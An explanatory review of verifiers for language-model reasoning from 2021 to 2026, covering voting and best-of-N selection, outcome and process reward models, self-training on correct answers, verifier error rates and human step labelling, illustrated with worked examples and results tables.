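# How verification of language model reasoning developed, from final-answer checks in 2021 to combined systems in 2026

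## What verifiers do and how they are used

A verifier is a model or program that judges whether a language model's solution to a problem is correct. Language models write solutions piece by piece, and an early mistake usually spoils the rest. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that the model has no mechanism for going back to correct such a mistake, and they trained a second model to judge the solutions. Researchers have since built many kinds of verifier, from programs that compare two numbers to models that write critiques. They use the verdicts mainly to choose which of several solutions to return and to reward the model that wrote the solutions so that it improves.

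GSM8K, the set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe and colleagues published alongside their verifier, contains problems like this one. Maya buys 3 boxes of 12 pens, gives 8 pens to her sister and shares the rest equally among 4 friends. How many pens does each friend get? A language model might write "3 × 12 = 36 pens; 36 − 8 = 28 pens left; 28 ÷ 4 = 7 pens each." The model that writes this is the generator. The written reasoning is the trace, each line of it is a step, and 7 is the final answer.

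Generators pick each next word partly at random, so five attempts at the problem give five traces, and some will be wrong. A verifier takes the problem and one trace and returns a verdict. The verdict may be accept or reject, or a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the solution is correct.

How a verifier works depends heavily on whether it has the correct answer. A short program can compare a final answer, such as 7, with an answer key, but only for problems that someone has already solved. A new problem has no key, so the verifier has to judge the reasoning in the trace.

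### Choosing among sampled solutions

The simplest way to use scores is best-of-N, which samples N solutions and returns the one with the highest score. Cobbe and colleagues did this with N = 100. A single wrong solution can be returned if the verifier scores it too highly, and larger samples are more likely to contain one. Their results got worse beyond 400 samples.

Majority voting needs no verifier. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled many traces per problem and took the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. They assumed that sound reasoning tends to reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to different ones. With 40 samples per problem, this raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model, on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%.

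They also tried weighting each vote by the generator's probability for the trace. Accuracy was 74.1%, no better than with a plain count, because the generator gave its correct and incorrect traces similar probabilities. A better weight, if one exists, has to come from a source other than these probabilities.

Extra samples also improve the accuracy of voting only up to a limit. Suppose the generator gives one answer with probability $p$ and a rival with a smaller probability $q$. A bound in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) implies that the rival wins a vote over $N$ samples with probability at most $e^{-N(\sqrt{p}-\sqrt{q})^2}$. For $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.3$, this bound is 0.36 at 40 samples and 0.006 at 200. Voting therefore settles quickly on the generator's most frequent answer, and if that answer is wrong, extra samples make voting more likely to select it. *The Majority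 is not always right* (2025) starts from cases where the samples include correct solutions, but only as a minority.

Verifier-weighted voting combines the two rules. Each solution votes for its own final answer, and its vote counts for as much as its verifier score. If solution $i$ has answer $a_i$ and score $s_i$, the rule picks

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\,a_i = a} s_i ,$$

the answer whose solutions have the largest summed score. Li, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*, introduced it as the "voting verifier". Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, used the same sum, then returned the highest-scoring trace among those that reached the winning answer.

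Here are five candidate solutions to Maya's problem, with invented scores.

| Candidate | Trace | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 12 = 36; 36 ÷ 4 = 9 | 9 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 12 ÷ 4 = 3; 3 × 3 = 9 | 9 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 3 × 12 = 36; 36 − 8 = 28; 28 ÷ 4 = 9 | 9 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 3 × 12 = 36; 36 − 8 = 28; 28 ÷ 4 = 7 | 7 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 12 − 8 = 4; 4 + 3 = 7 | 7 | 0.62 |

Majority voting picks 9, by three votes to two. Best-of-N also picks 9, because candidate 1 has the top score even though it forgets the sister. Verifier-weighted voting picks 7, because the scores of its two solutions sum to 1.46, while those of the three solutions that say 9 sum to 1.28 (0.91 + 0.22 + 0.15). If candidate 2 had scored 0.45 instead of 0.22, the sum for 9 would have been 1.51, and weighted voting would also have picked the wrong answer.

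Li and colleagues compared the three rules on real problems, with 100 traces per question and a small verifier that they had trained on 1,000 questions with known answers. These are the percentages of GSM8K problems solved with three OpenAI models as generators:

| Generator | Majority voting | Best-of-N | Verifier-weighted voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 21.3 | 27.0 | 30.6 |
| text-davinci-002 | 61.3 | 62.7 | 68.9 |
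| code-davinci-002 | 80.0 | 65.9 | 82.3 |

In the last row, which has the strongest generator, choosing the solution the verifier scored highest (best-of-N) did 14 points worse than a plain vote, yet using the same scores to weight the votes still helped. Presumably errors in individual scores partly cancel when summed, whereas best-of-N tends to pick the most overrated solutions. The ranking of the methods varies, though. On CLUTRR, a test of working out family relationships from short stories, plain voting with code-davinci-002 reached 43.8%, while best-of-N and weighted voting both reached 95.9%. Uesato and colleagues found only a small advantage for weighted voting over best-of-N, about one percentage point for their basic model.

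*Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that weighted voting can also fall short in the worst case, even with exact scores, and that a larger N does not necessarily help. For example, a good but imperfect verifier might score 100 traces. If 60 share a wrong answer and score 0.1 each, while 5 reach the right answer and score 1.0 each, the wrong answer wins by 6 to 5, whereas best-of-N would have chosen the right one. Doubling the sample would double both sums, so the wrong answer would still win.

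Both voting rules also need final answers that a program can match exactly. They work for numbers and multiple-choice letters but not for proofs, which have no short final answer to count.

### Rewarding a generator during training

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. The generator samples several traces for a problem, a verifier gives each one a reward, and an update to the generator's parameters makes the well-rewarded traces more probable and the others less so. In symbols, training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to increase

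$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[R(x, y)],$$

the average reward $R$ over problems $x$ and the traces $y$ that the generator samples for them. If the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, $J$ is simply the probability that the verifier accepts.

A common version of the update compares each reward with the average for its group. If an answer key is used to check Maya's problem, candidates 4 and 5, which reached 7, get 1, the other three get 0, and the average is 0.4. The update makes candidates 4 and 5 more likely because their rewards are 0.6 above the average, and makes the other three less likely because theirs are 0.4 below it. If all five had reached 7, every difference would be zero and the update would not change the generator.

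Where no answer key exists, researchers can train a model, called a reward model, to supply the reward. Lambert explains in *Reward Modeling* that the most common kind learns from pairs of responses and predicts which one a person would prefer. For reasoning problems, the model instead predicts correctness, and Uesato and colleagues treat "reward model" and "verifier" as synonyms. The literature distinguishes outcome reward models (ORMs), which learn from labels that record only whether the final answer was right, from process reward models (PRMs), which score each step. Lambert traces the term "outcome reward model" to 2022, a year after the method it describes, and notes that some authors now use it for any verifier that predicts whether a solution is correct.

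In a use that falls between selection and reinforcement learning, a verifier filters the generator's own traces, and the accepted ones become ordinary training examples. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists this as a separate use.

A verifier that does well at one of these jobs may do badly at another. Liu and colleagues find that PRMs are often better than ORMs for selecting solutions, but that their advantage is much less clear in reinforcement learning. The generator stays fixed during selection, but training keeps changing it towards whatever the verifier rewards, including outputs the verifier rewards by mistake.

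### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a wrong solution that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a right one that it rejects. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, define the two error rates as

$$\rho^{+} = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong}), \qquad \rho^{-} = P(\text{reject} \mid \text{right}).$$

A program that compares text character by character produces a false negative when the key has "1/2" and the solution has "0.5". Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers and model judges by accepting wrong ones, but there are exceptions, such as a learned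 reward model in the review that rejected 39.2% of correct responses and accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones.

All such rates depend on what counts as "right". Candidate 5 takes 8 pens from a single box, adds the number of boxes and reaches the correct answer, 7, by luck. Accepting it is correct if the standard is the final answer, but a false positive if the standard is sound reasoning, and comparing the result with an answer key will never reveal the error. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for checking reasoning against outcomes, points out that learned answer-checkers miss such errors just as rule-based ones do, since both look only at the result. To separate these standards, Uesato and colleagues measured both how often the final answer was wrong and how often a trace with the right final answer still contained a bad step.

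How much harm each kind of error does also depends on how the verifier is used. When a system is choosing among 100 solutions, rejecting a few good ones does little harm if another good one remains, but in best-of-N selection a single false positive is chosen if it has the top score. A lucky trace can even help in a weighted vote. Without candidate 5's 0.62, the vote on Maya's problem would have gone to 9.

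In training, the same trace does damage because it earns the same reward as candidate 4, and the update makes both more common. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out when this lowers correctness. Average reward depends on the total share of solutions accepted, not on how many of those are correct, so it rises while correctness falls if accepted errors grow fast enough.

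### What a verifier judges, and where its labels come from

Verifiers differ in what they judge and in where their training labels come from, two properties that are easy to confuse. A verifier may judge the final answer, a single step, or the whole argument, which means checking whether the steps together establish the conclusion with nothing missing. People can produce the labels by reading traces and marking the mistakes, or an answer key can be used to label a whole solution by its result. A program can also label a step by having a generator finish the solution many times from that point and counting how often it reaches the known answer. Labels can also come from another language model's judgements.

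Any of these sources can be paired with more than one object. The ORM that Uesato and colleagues trained gives a prediction after every step, but its training label at each step is whether the finished solution matched the reference answer. Both steps of candidate 5 would therefore be labeled correct. Their PRM also gives a prediction after every step, but it learned from people who marked the first serious mistake in each trace, so both steps would be labeled wrong. A score on each step therefore doesn't guarantee that a person or program checked any step, and from 2024 researchers built tests of whether such scores find the error.

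The word "level" adds to the confusion. In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) counts at least five meanings of it across 17 papers on verification, including how finely a scheme divides the text and what ground truth its verdicts are based on. Yin points out that these two are independent, so dividing a solution into smaller pieces does not by itself make the judgement of each piece more trustworthy.

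### How surveys order the history

Several recent surveys present verifiers as a sequence. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) starts with outcome verifiers, moves to process-based ones and ends with verifiers combined with majority voting. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, describe a shift from outcome signals to process supervision. Others sort verifiers by type. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides them into symbolic, learned and hybrid, while Liu and colleagues sort them by whether they score solutions or steps and whether they output only a number or a written critique.

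These categories are a reasonable way to sort methods, but they overlap in time. The tutorial lists the combination of verifiers with voting last, yet it is as old as the trained verifier. Cobbe and colleagues let their top-ranked solutions vote in 2021. Li and colleagues published the weighted version in June 2022, five months before Uesato and colleagues reported their PRM with human step labels.

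DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, fits the sequences worst. DeepSeek trained it using fixed rules that check final answers, well after process reward models had become popular. Yet V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, list it under "early" heuristic methods, before the trained verifiers of 2021. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, put its rewards on the lowest rung of a five-rung ladder, below learned reward models, because they rank methods by how much continuing human input they need, and an answer key needs a new answer for every problem. They note that the boundaries are not always sharp and that a single training pipeline can sit on two rungs.

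## 2021–2022: Verifiers trained on final answers

In 2021 the usual way to improve a language model at a task was fine-tuning, which means training it further on worked examples of that task. Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned several sizes of GPT-3, the company's 2020 language model, on GSM8K. The largest had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of model size. At that rate, a model would need $10^{16}$ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3, to solve 80% of the test problems. The team estimated that the 175-billion-parameter model would need at least a hundred times more training data to reach the same score.

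Cobbe and colleagues used math problems that a bright middle-school student could solve in two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Paid writers composed the problems and wrote out the solutions in ordinary language. When a 6-billion-parameter model was trained to give only the final answer, without the written steps, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. But each step is also another chance for a mistake, so the researchers looked for a way to catch mistakes that did not depend on a larger model to generate the solutions.

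Shen, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Generate & Rank*, had tried a similar idea a month earlier on a narrower kind of solution, a single arithmetic expression. For Maya's problem, this would be (3 × 12 − 8) ÷ 4. A generator wrote the expressions, and a ranker chose among ten candidates. A program labelled the ranker's training candidates by calculating each one's result and comparing it with that of the reference expression. Some of these training candidates came from the generator, and others were reference expressions that the program had altered, for example by deleting a number or changing an operator.

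Shen and colleagues trained a single network jointly to generate solutions and rank them. On Math23K, a set of about 23,000 Chinese word problems, accuracy rose from 80.8% for a generator trained alone to 85.4% for the full system. The jointly trained generator reached 83.4% without the ranker, so joint training accounted for more than half of the gain. The full system helped most on long expressions, adding 17.6 points on problems with five operations, compared with 0.6 points on problems with one, although only 3.4% of the problems were that long.

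### The training recipe

Cobbe and colleagues worked with full written solutions and used separate networks for the generator and the verifier. Their recipe has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a generator on the 7,500 training problems for two epochs, meaning two passes through the data.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem, and label each solution 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
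3. Train a verifier for one epoch on the resulting 750,000 or so labeled solutions.

The researchers stopped training the generator early. With more epochs, its accuracy on a single attempt kept improving, but the chance that 100 attempts included a correct one soon dropped because the generator became overconfident and its solutions less varied. A set of 100 nearly identical solutions gives a verifier little to learn from or choose between. Because the generator and verifier were separate networks, the researchers could stop training the generator without also limiting the verifier's training.

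The verifier starts as a copy of the generator, with a small addition that lets it output a score. Its training minimises the sum of two terms:

$$L = \sum_{t}(v_t - y)^2 \;-\; \sum_{t}\log p(w_t \mid x, w_{<t}).$$

The first term, the verifier loss, is the squared difference between $y$, the label of a sampled solution, and $v_t$, the verifier's score after the solution's $t$-th token (a word or piece of a word). If the label is 1 and the score is 0.3, the penalty at that token is $(1 - 0.3)^2 = 0.49$. The second term is the ordinary language-modelling objective, which trains the network to predict each token $w_t$ of a human-written solution from the problem $x$ and the tokens before it. Cobbe and colleagues found that including this term improved the verifier, presumably because a network that models the language of solutions well is better at distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect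 ones. For the verifier loss, cross-entropy, another standard penalty for wrong predictions, worked about as well as squared error.

### Results on GSM8K

With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator paired with a verifier of the same size did slightly better than the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. The verifier chose among 100 solutions from the generator, while the larger model answered once. Cobbe and colleagues compare the gain from verification to a 30-fold increase in model size. But writing and scoring 100 solutions with the smaller models takes roughly seven times as much computation per problem as generating one answer with the larger model. In its announcement of the work, OpenAI reported that the system solved 55% of a set of test problems on which a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%.

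The verifier did not help when training data was scarce. The researchers' explanation is that each training problem appears with 100 solutions, so a verifier trained on only a few problems can memorize their correct answers before it learns anything general about good reasoning. The 175-billion-parameter verifier began to help with fewer training problems than the smaller one needed.

Sampling more solutions per problem improved accuracy up to about 400 samples, after which accuracy fell. Taking a vote among the top-ranked solutions improved accuracy further. The best number of solutions to include in the vote was three to five with 100 samples and about 30 with 3,200.

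Cobbe and colleagues also varied the sizes of the generator and the verifier separately. A large generator with a small verifier clearly outperformed a small generator with a large verifier. They took this as a sign that verifiers may often rely on coarse cues instead of checking solutions thoroughly.

Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *TinyGSM*, later found the opposite about size. These are the percentages of GSM8K problems that their systems solved when the verifier chose among 48 solutions:

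| Verifier parameters | Generator: 125 million | Generator: 350 million | Generator: 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 68.9 | 68.8 | 71.7 |
| 350 million | 67.3 | 71.3 | 78.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 76.1 | 79.2 | 81.5 |

A small generator with a large verifier scored 76.1%, while a large generator with a small verifier scored 71.7%. The difference probably comes from how Liu and colleagues trained the generators. They used 12.3 million synthetic problems with Python solutions, all written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. After this training, the smallest generator solved 63.1% of the test problems on its own and the largest solved 68.2%, so there was little to gain from a bigger generator. The right pairing therefore seems to depend on how good the generator already is.

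Their best pair also passed 80%, scoring 81.5% with 2.6 billion parameters in total, far fewer than the $10^{16}$ estimated in 2021. That estimate assumed the same training set and no verifier. The pair used a different training set and a verifier, which accounted for 13 percentage points of the score.

### A score after every token

The loss above trains the verifier to predict, after every token, the label of the finished solution. Cobbe and colleagues compared this token-level verifier with a solution-level one, which gives a single score after the last token. The token-level verifier learned more slowly at first but ended up more accurate, while the solution-level one soon began to overfit, fitting its training examples at the expense of new ones. The researchers guessed that scoring unfinished solutions pushes the network to assess the reasoning instead of memorising answers. Dropout,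 a standard remedy for overfitting that randomly disables parts of a network during training, made the solution-level verifier perform similarly, so much of the token-level verifier's advantage may have been protection against overfitting. In 2023, Liu and colleagues also found token-level training consistently better.

It may seem odd to label the first step of a solution with the correctness of an answer that comes several steps later. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, worked out what a verifier learns from such labels. Suppose ten sampled solutions to Maya's problem begin with "3 × 12 = 36", and six of them go on to reach 7. At that point in the text the ten solutions are identical, so the verifier has to give them all the same score $v$, but six carry the label 1 and four the label 0. The total penalty is

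$$6(v-1)^2 + 4v^2,$$

which is smallest at $v = 0.6$. In general, the best score for any beginning $x$ is

$$v(x) = \frac{\text{number of samples that begin with } x \text{ and end correctly}}{\text{number of samples that begin with } x},$$

an estimate of the probability that the generator will reach the right answer from there. Reinforcement learning calls this quantity a value function. In practice few long beginnings occur more than once, so the verifier has to generalise from similar ones.

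A step's score depends on the generator as well as on whether the step is correct. "3 × 12 = 36" is correct, but it scores 0.6 because this generator often forgets the pens that go to Maya's sister. The same step would score higher with a better generator. A mistaken step can also score well if the generator tends to reach the right answer anyway. The score becomes a judgement of whether the answer is right only at the end, when the answer is visible.

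For this reason, the later distinction between outcome and process reward models is less clear than their names suggest. Researchers also have not agreed on what "process reward model" (PRM) means. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some use the term for models that estimate the chance of eventually reaching the correct answer, and others only for models that judge whether each step is correct.

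Researchers have since found other ways to get step scores from answer labels. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) defines the score of a whole solution as

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to solution $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability under a fixed reference model, and $\beta$ is a constant. The logarithm of a solution's probability is a sum over its tokens, so the score splits into a contribution from each step. Training needs labels only for whole solutions, and adding step labels from an existing dataset brought no further improvement. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model writes out its thoughts about a solution, marks each step valid or invalid, and then gives a verdict on the whole. Only the verdict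 affects its reward, yet the method uses the step marks as its step labels.

### Training the generator on its own correct solutions

An answer key can also improve the generator directly, without a trained verifier. *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had a generator attempt every problem in a training set, kept the solutions that reached the right answer, fine-tuned on them, and repeated the process with the improved generator. Each round of fine-tuning started from the original model to avoid overfitting. Apart from about ten worked examples that show the generator what a written solution looks like, the method needs only final answers.

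This loop eventually stalls because problems that the generator never solves contribute nothing to its training. Zelikman and colleagues therefore added a step called rationalization. For each failed problem, they gave the generator the correct answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that leads to it. If the reasoning ended at that answer, they added it to the training data without the hint.

They tested the method on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 60.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on the answers alone, 68.8% with the basic loop, and 72.5% with rationalization. A fine-tuned GPT-3, 30 times larger, had scored 73.0%. On GSM8K, GPT-J scored 5.8%, 10.1% and 10.7% in the same three conditions, so the basic loop nearly doubled a very low score and rationalization added little.

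Zelikman and colleagues point out that keeping only the correct solutions approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The gradient of the average reward, which gives the direction in which to adjust the parameters, is

$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)\,\nabla \log p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{r}_i \mid x_i)\right],$$

where $\hat{r}_i$ is the sampled reasoning for problem $x_i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the answer it reaches and $y_i$ is the correct answer. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is zero for wrong answers, so those samples drop out, just as they do when the method filters them. Rewards based on checked answers returned on a much larger scale in 2025.

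### Lucky answers and overrated solutions

Both methods treat a solution as good if its final answer is right, and Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that some of their "correct" training solutions contained flawed reasoning. The problem is worse when answers are easy to guess. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so bad reasoning reaches the right answer by chance about one time in five. Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling more solutions with more randomness as an alternative to rationalization. This produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and in their arithmetic experiments the written working became meaningless and the model stopped improving.

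Stronger generators still make such errors. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gives examples from competition problems, including one solution with no intermediate calculations and another that assumes three values of an unknown function without justification. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) counts false positives on 32 questions for several leading 2025 models. They made up 4 of 29 cases for OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking and 12 of 25 for its o4-mini. These rates overstate the general problem, because on all of these questions a baseline model had reached the right answer only through bad reasoning.

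There is some evidence that lucky answers also make verifiers worse. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), outcome verifiers trained on a large process reward model's (PRM's) judgments of whole solutions did noticeably better than those trained on final-answer checks. This is probably because the PRM could reject solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. According to the paper, the set of competition problems it used, MATH, probably exaggerates the effect. The direct remedy was to have people label each step, which researchers were already trying in 2022.

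Verifiers also badly overrate some wrong solutions. Cobbe and colleagues blamed this for the fall in accuracy beyond 400 samples. They called these solutions adversarial, though nobody designs them to fool the verifier. In one of their examples, the verifier accepts a solution that subtracts an amount from the price of the wrong jewel.

Using a verifier before solutions are complete can make results worse. In guided search, the verifier scores unfinished solutions and the system continues only the highest-scoring ones, so a bad score can eliminate a solution that would have turned out right. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares this method with repeatedly sampling complete solutions. Guided search did better at a sample size of one. But in one set of experiments with answer-trained verifiers, repeated sampling overtook it at a sample size of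 4 and led by about 20% at 32. Training verifiers on step labels did not remove the problem.

### Reading the generator's hidden states

Researchers still train verifiers on final answers, largely because the labels are easy to obtain. A recent example, *HSRM* (Hidden-State Reward Model; Li and Zhu, 2026), also needs very little compute to run. As a language model writes, it computes a hidden state for each token, a long list of numbers that it uses to predict the next token. *HSRM* collects the hidden state at the end of each reasoning step and feeds this sequence, instead of the text, to a network with about 2 million parameters, which returns one score for the solution.

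For training, they sample 64 solutions to each problem and label them by their final answers, much as Cobbe and colleagues did. The loss is different, however. If $R$ is the set of right solutions to a problem, $W$ the set of wrong ones and $s_i$ the score of solution $i$, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{|R||W|}\sum_{i \in R}\sum_{j \in W}\log\left(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\right).$$

The loss is small when every right solution scores well above every wrong solution to the same problem, as best-of-N selection requires. It doesn't force any order among the right solutions. On GSM8K, with a 1.7-billion-parameter generator, this loss gave 85.9% accuracy, compared with 83.9% for a loss that treats each solution separately.

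Li and Zhu tested HSRM on four sets of mathematics problems with four sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models. When choosing among eight solutions, HSRM matched or beat a 55-million-parameter verifier that reads text in 15 of the 16 combinations of problem set and model size. It nearly equaled a 7-billion-parameter PRM on GSM8K while using roughly 100,000 times less computation per solution, but the PRM did better on the harder sets.

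HSRM's margins over much simpler methods were small. Li and Zhu also tried rules that need no training, such as taking the shortest solution or the one the generator gave the highest probability. Against the best such rule for each combination, HSRM won 12 times, tied twice and lost twice, and it won by more than two points only once. The comparison favours the simple rules, since nobody would know in advance which one to use.

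When a model thinks at length before answering, HSRM ranks solutions better if it leaves out the hidden states from the thinking. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 in thinking mode, HSRM ranked a right solution above a wrong one about 67% of the time using the whole trace, and about 88% using only the part after the thinking. Li and Zhu suggest that states from the middle of the thinking may reflect an idea the model later abandons.

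Verifiers also still often choose a wrong solution when a correct one is available. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta wrote eight solutions to each MATH-500 problem, at least one was correct for 76.3% of the problems, but HSRM chose a correct one for only 47.9%.

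## 2022–2023: Verifiers trained on human labels for each step

A final-answer label covers a whole solution, so a solution with five correct steps and one mistake counts as entirely wrong. In June 2022 Li and colleagues, who introduced the voting verifier, tried to label individual steps without human annotators. Their program compares each wrong solution with sampled solutions to the same problem that reached the right answer. It marks a step as correct if one of the successful solutions contains a step with the same result. It marks the first step without a match, and every step after it, as wrong.

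Among the five solutions to Maya's problem, candidates 4 and 5 reached the right answer. Candidate 4's results were 36, 28 and 7, and candidate 5's were 4 and 7. Candidate 3's were 36, 28 and 9, so the program labels its first two steps correct and its last one wrong. Those labels are sensible, but the method can also credit a bad step or mark a good one as a mistake. Candidate 5 got its 4 by taking all 8 pens from a single box, and a failed solution that began the same way would get credit for that step. Another solution might first split the 36 pens four ways, giving 9 each, and plan to take 2 off each share for the sister. If it later failed, and no successful sample had taken that route, the program would mark the 9 as a mistake.

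For tasks in words instead of numbers, Li and colleagues used an existing language model to decide whether two steps meant the same thing. They then trained the verifier on the sum

$$L = L_0 + \alpha L_1,$$

where $L_0$ is the loss for judging the whole solution, $L_1$ adds up the losses for judging each step, and $\alpha$ sets how much the steps count. They chose $\alpha$ from values between 0 and 0.3.

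The step labels changed accuracy only slightly. On GSM8K, accuracy with weighted voting rose from 30.6% to 30.9% with davinci and from 68.9% to 70.2% with text-davinci-002, but fell from 82.3% to 81.5% with code-davinci-002, the strongest generator. Li and colleagues suggest that this model already wrote good steps and had less to gain. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by about one point or less with all three generators.

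The effect on the traces was easier to see. Master's students read traces for 200 GSM8K questions and marked every step that was incorrect or otherwise unsatisfactory. On questions the system got right, 40% of randomly chosen traces contained unnecessary steps, compared with 31% of the ordinary verifier's top-ranked traces and 20% of the step-aware verifier's. On questions the system got wrong, the step-aware verifier's choice contained more correct steps before the first mistake in 33% of cases and fewer in 17%.

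### People mark the first mistake

Five months later, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind replaced the matching program with human annotators, using a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K. Each annotator saw a problem, its reference solution and a solution from the model, and marked the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect or if the solution could no longer be correct "without undoing that step". The second criterion covers steps that take a wrong approach even though their arithmetic is correct, such as candidate 5's 12 − 8 = 4. Every step before the mark was labeled "correct", and the marked step and all later ones were labeled "incorrect".

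Finding suitable annotators took some effort, even for grade-school arithmetic. The researchers tested 91 candidates on four solutions in which three of the researchers had agreed on the first mistake. The 21 candidates who found at least three of the four mistakes qualified. The researchers later discarded the work of four of these annotators, about a fifth of the data, because they disagreed too often with the others. The remaining data covered 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, with 9,856 step labels. At first the researchers had also asked annotators to correct the bad step, but they dropped this because they could not specify the task precisely enough.

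Because the budget was small, the team collected labels only on problems where a majority vote of the model's solutions was wrong, and had three solutions labeled for each problem.

Step labels and final-answer labels teach a verifier to estimate different things. After steps $s_1, \dots, s_t$ of a solution to problem $x$,

$$\text{ORM} \approx P(\text{final answer right} \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_t),$$

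$$\text{PRM} \approx P(s_1, \dots, s_t \text{ all correct} \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_t).$$

Only the ORM's estimate depends on what the generator is likely to do next. In practice, the two models were less separate than the formulas suggest. Because Uesato and colleagues had so few step labels, they started the PRM from the trained ORM's parameters and adjusted it gently, so it had also learned from many final-answer labels.

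### Right answers with wrong reasoning

For each system, Uesato and colleagues reported the final-answer error, which is the share of problems with a wrong answer, and the trace error:

$$\text{trace error} = \frac{\text{right-answer solutions with at least one incorrect step}}{\text{right-answer solutions}}.$$

Checking final answers against a key does not catch trace errors, which are mistakes in the reasoning steps. These mistakes could mislead a student without warning, so two annotators read solutions to 200 problems for each system.

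The systems differed in how the generator learned and in how they chose among 96 sampled solutions. Some generators learned from the human-written solutions in GSM8K. Others saw only five worked examples and then learned from their own solutions that reached the right answer, which is the STaR method. In a third approach, the generator learned from those of its own solutions or steps that a verifier scored highest. When a verifier made the final choice, it did so by weighted voting. These are the main results, in percent:

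| What the generator learned from | Choice among solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own right-answer solutions | Majority voting | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human solutions | Majority voting | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Own right-answer solutions | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Own solutions that the ORM preferred | ORM | 13.8 | 5.5 |
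| Human solutions, then own solutions that the ORM preferred | ORM | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Human solutions, then own steps that the PRM preferred | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 |

The final-answer errors in the first two rows are nearly the same, but the generator that learned only from answers made far more mistakes in its reasoning. If only the final answer matters, learning from answers is more efficient, because it needs one to four tokens of human-provided text per problem, while a written solution takes hundreds.

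Uesato and colleagues chose one solution from the answer-trained generator as an especially bad example. The problem is to find how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The generator correctly worked out 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. It then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", but still multiplied 6 by 2 and got the right answer, 12.

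Using a verifier to choose the solution reduced both kinds of error, and the source of the verifier's labels made little difference. With the generator that learned from human solutions, the ORM reduced trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%, and the PRM reduced it to 3.5%. The difference between the two verifiers is about two solutions out of 200, which is much smaller than the disagreement between annotators. The ORM's trace error is 0.6% if a step counts as wrong only when both annotators said so, and 8.3% if one annotator is enough.

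Judging solutions with right answers was harder than finding the mistake in a wrong one. For the training data, annotators agreed on the first incorrect step 92% of the time. For right-answer solutions, they agreed 87% of the time on whether the whole trace was sound, but much of that agreement would have occurred by chance because most traces were sound. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. The researchers printed five randomly selected trace errors and thought one was a correct solution that an annotator had rejected because of a blank step.

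Uesato and colleagues also tried replacing the human labels with labels from Li and colleagues' program. The final-answer error was 15.9%, slightly higher than with the ORM or the PRM.

Verifier scores were also useful for deciding when not to answer. With the PRM and the generator trained on human solutions, declining to answer the 30% of problems with the lowest scores reduced the error rate on answered problems from 14.1% to 2.7%.

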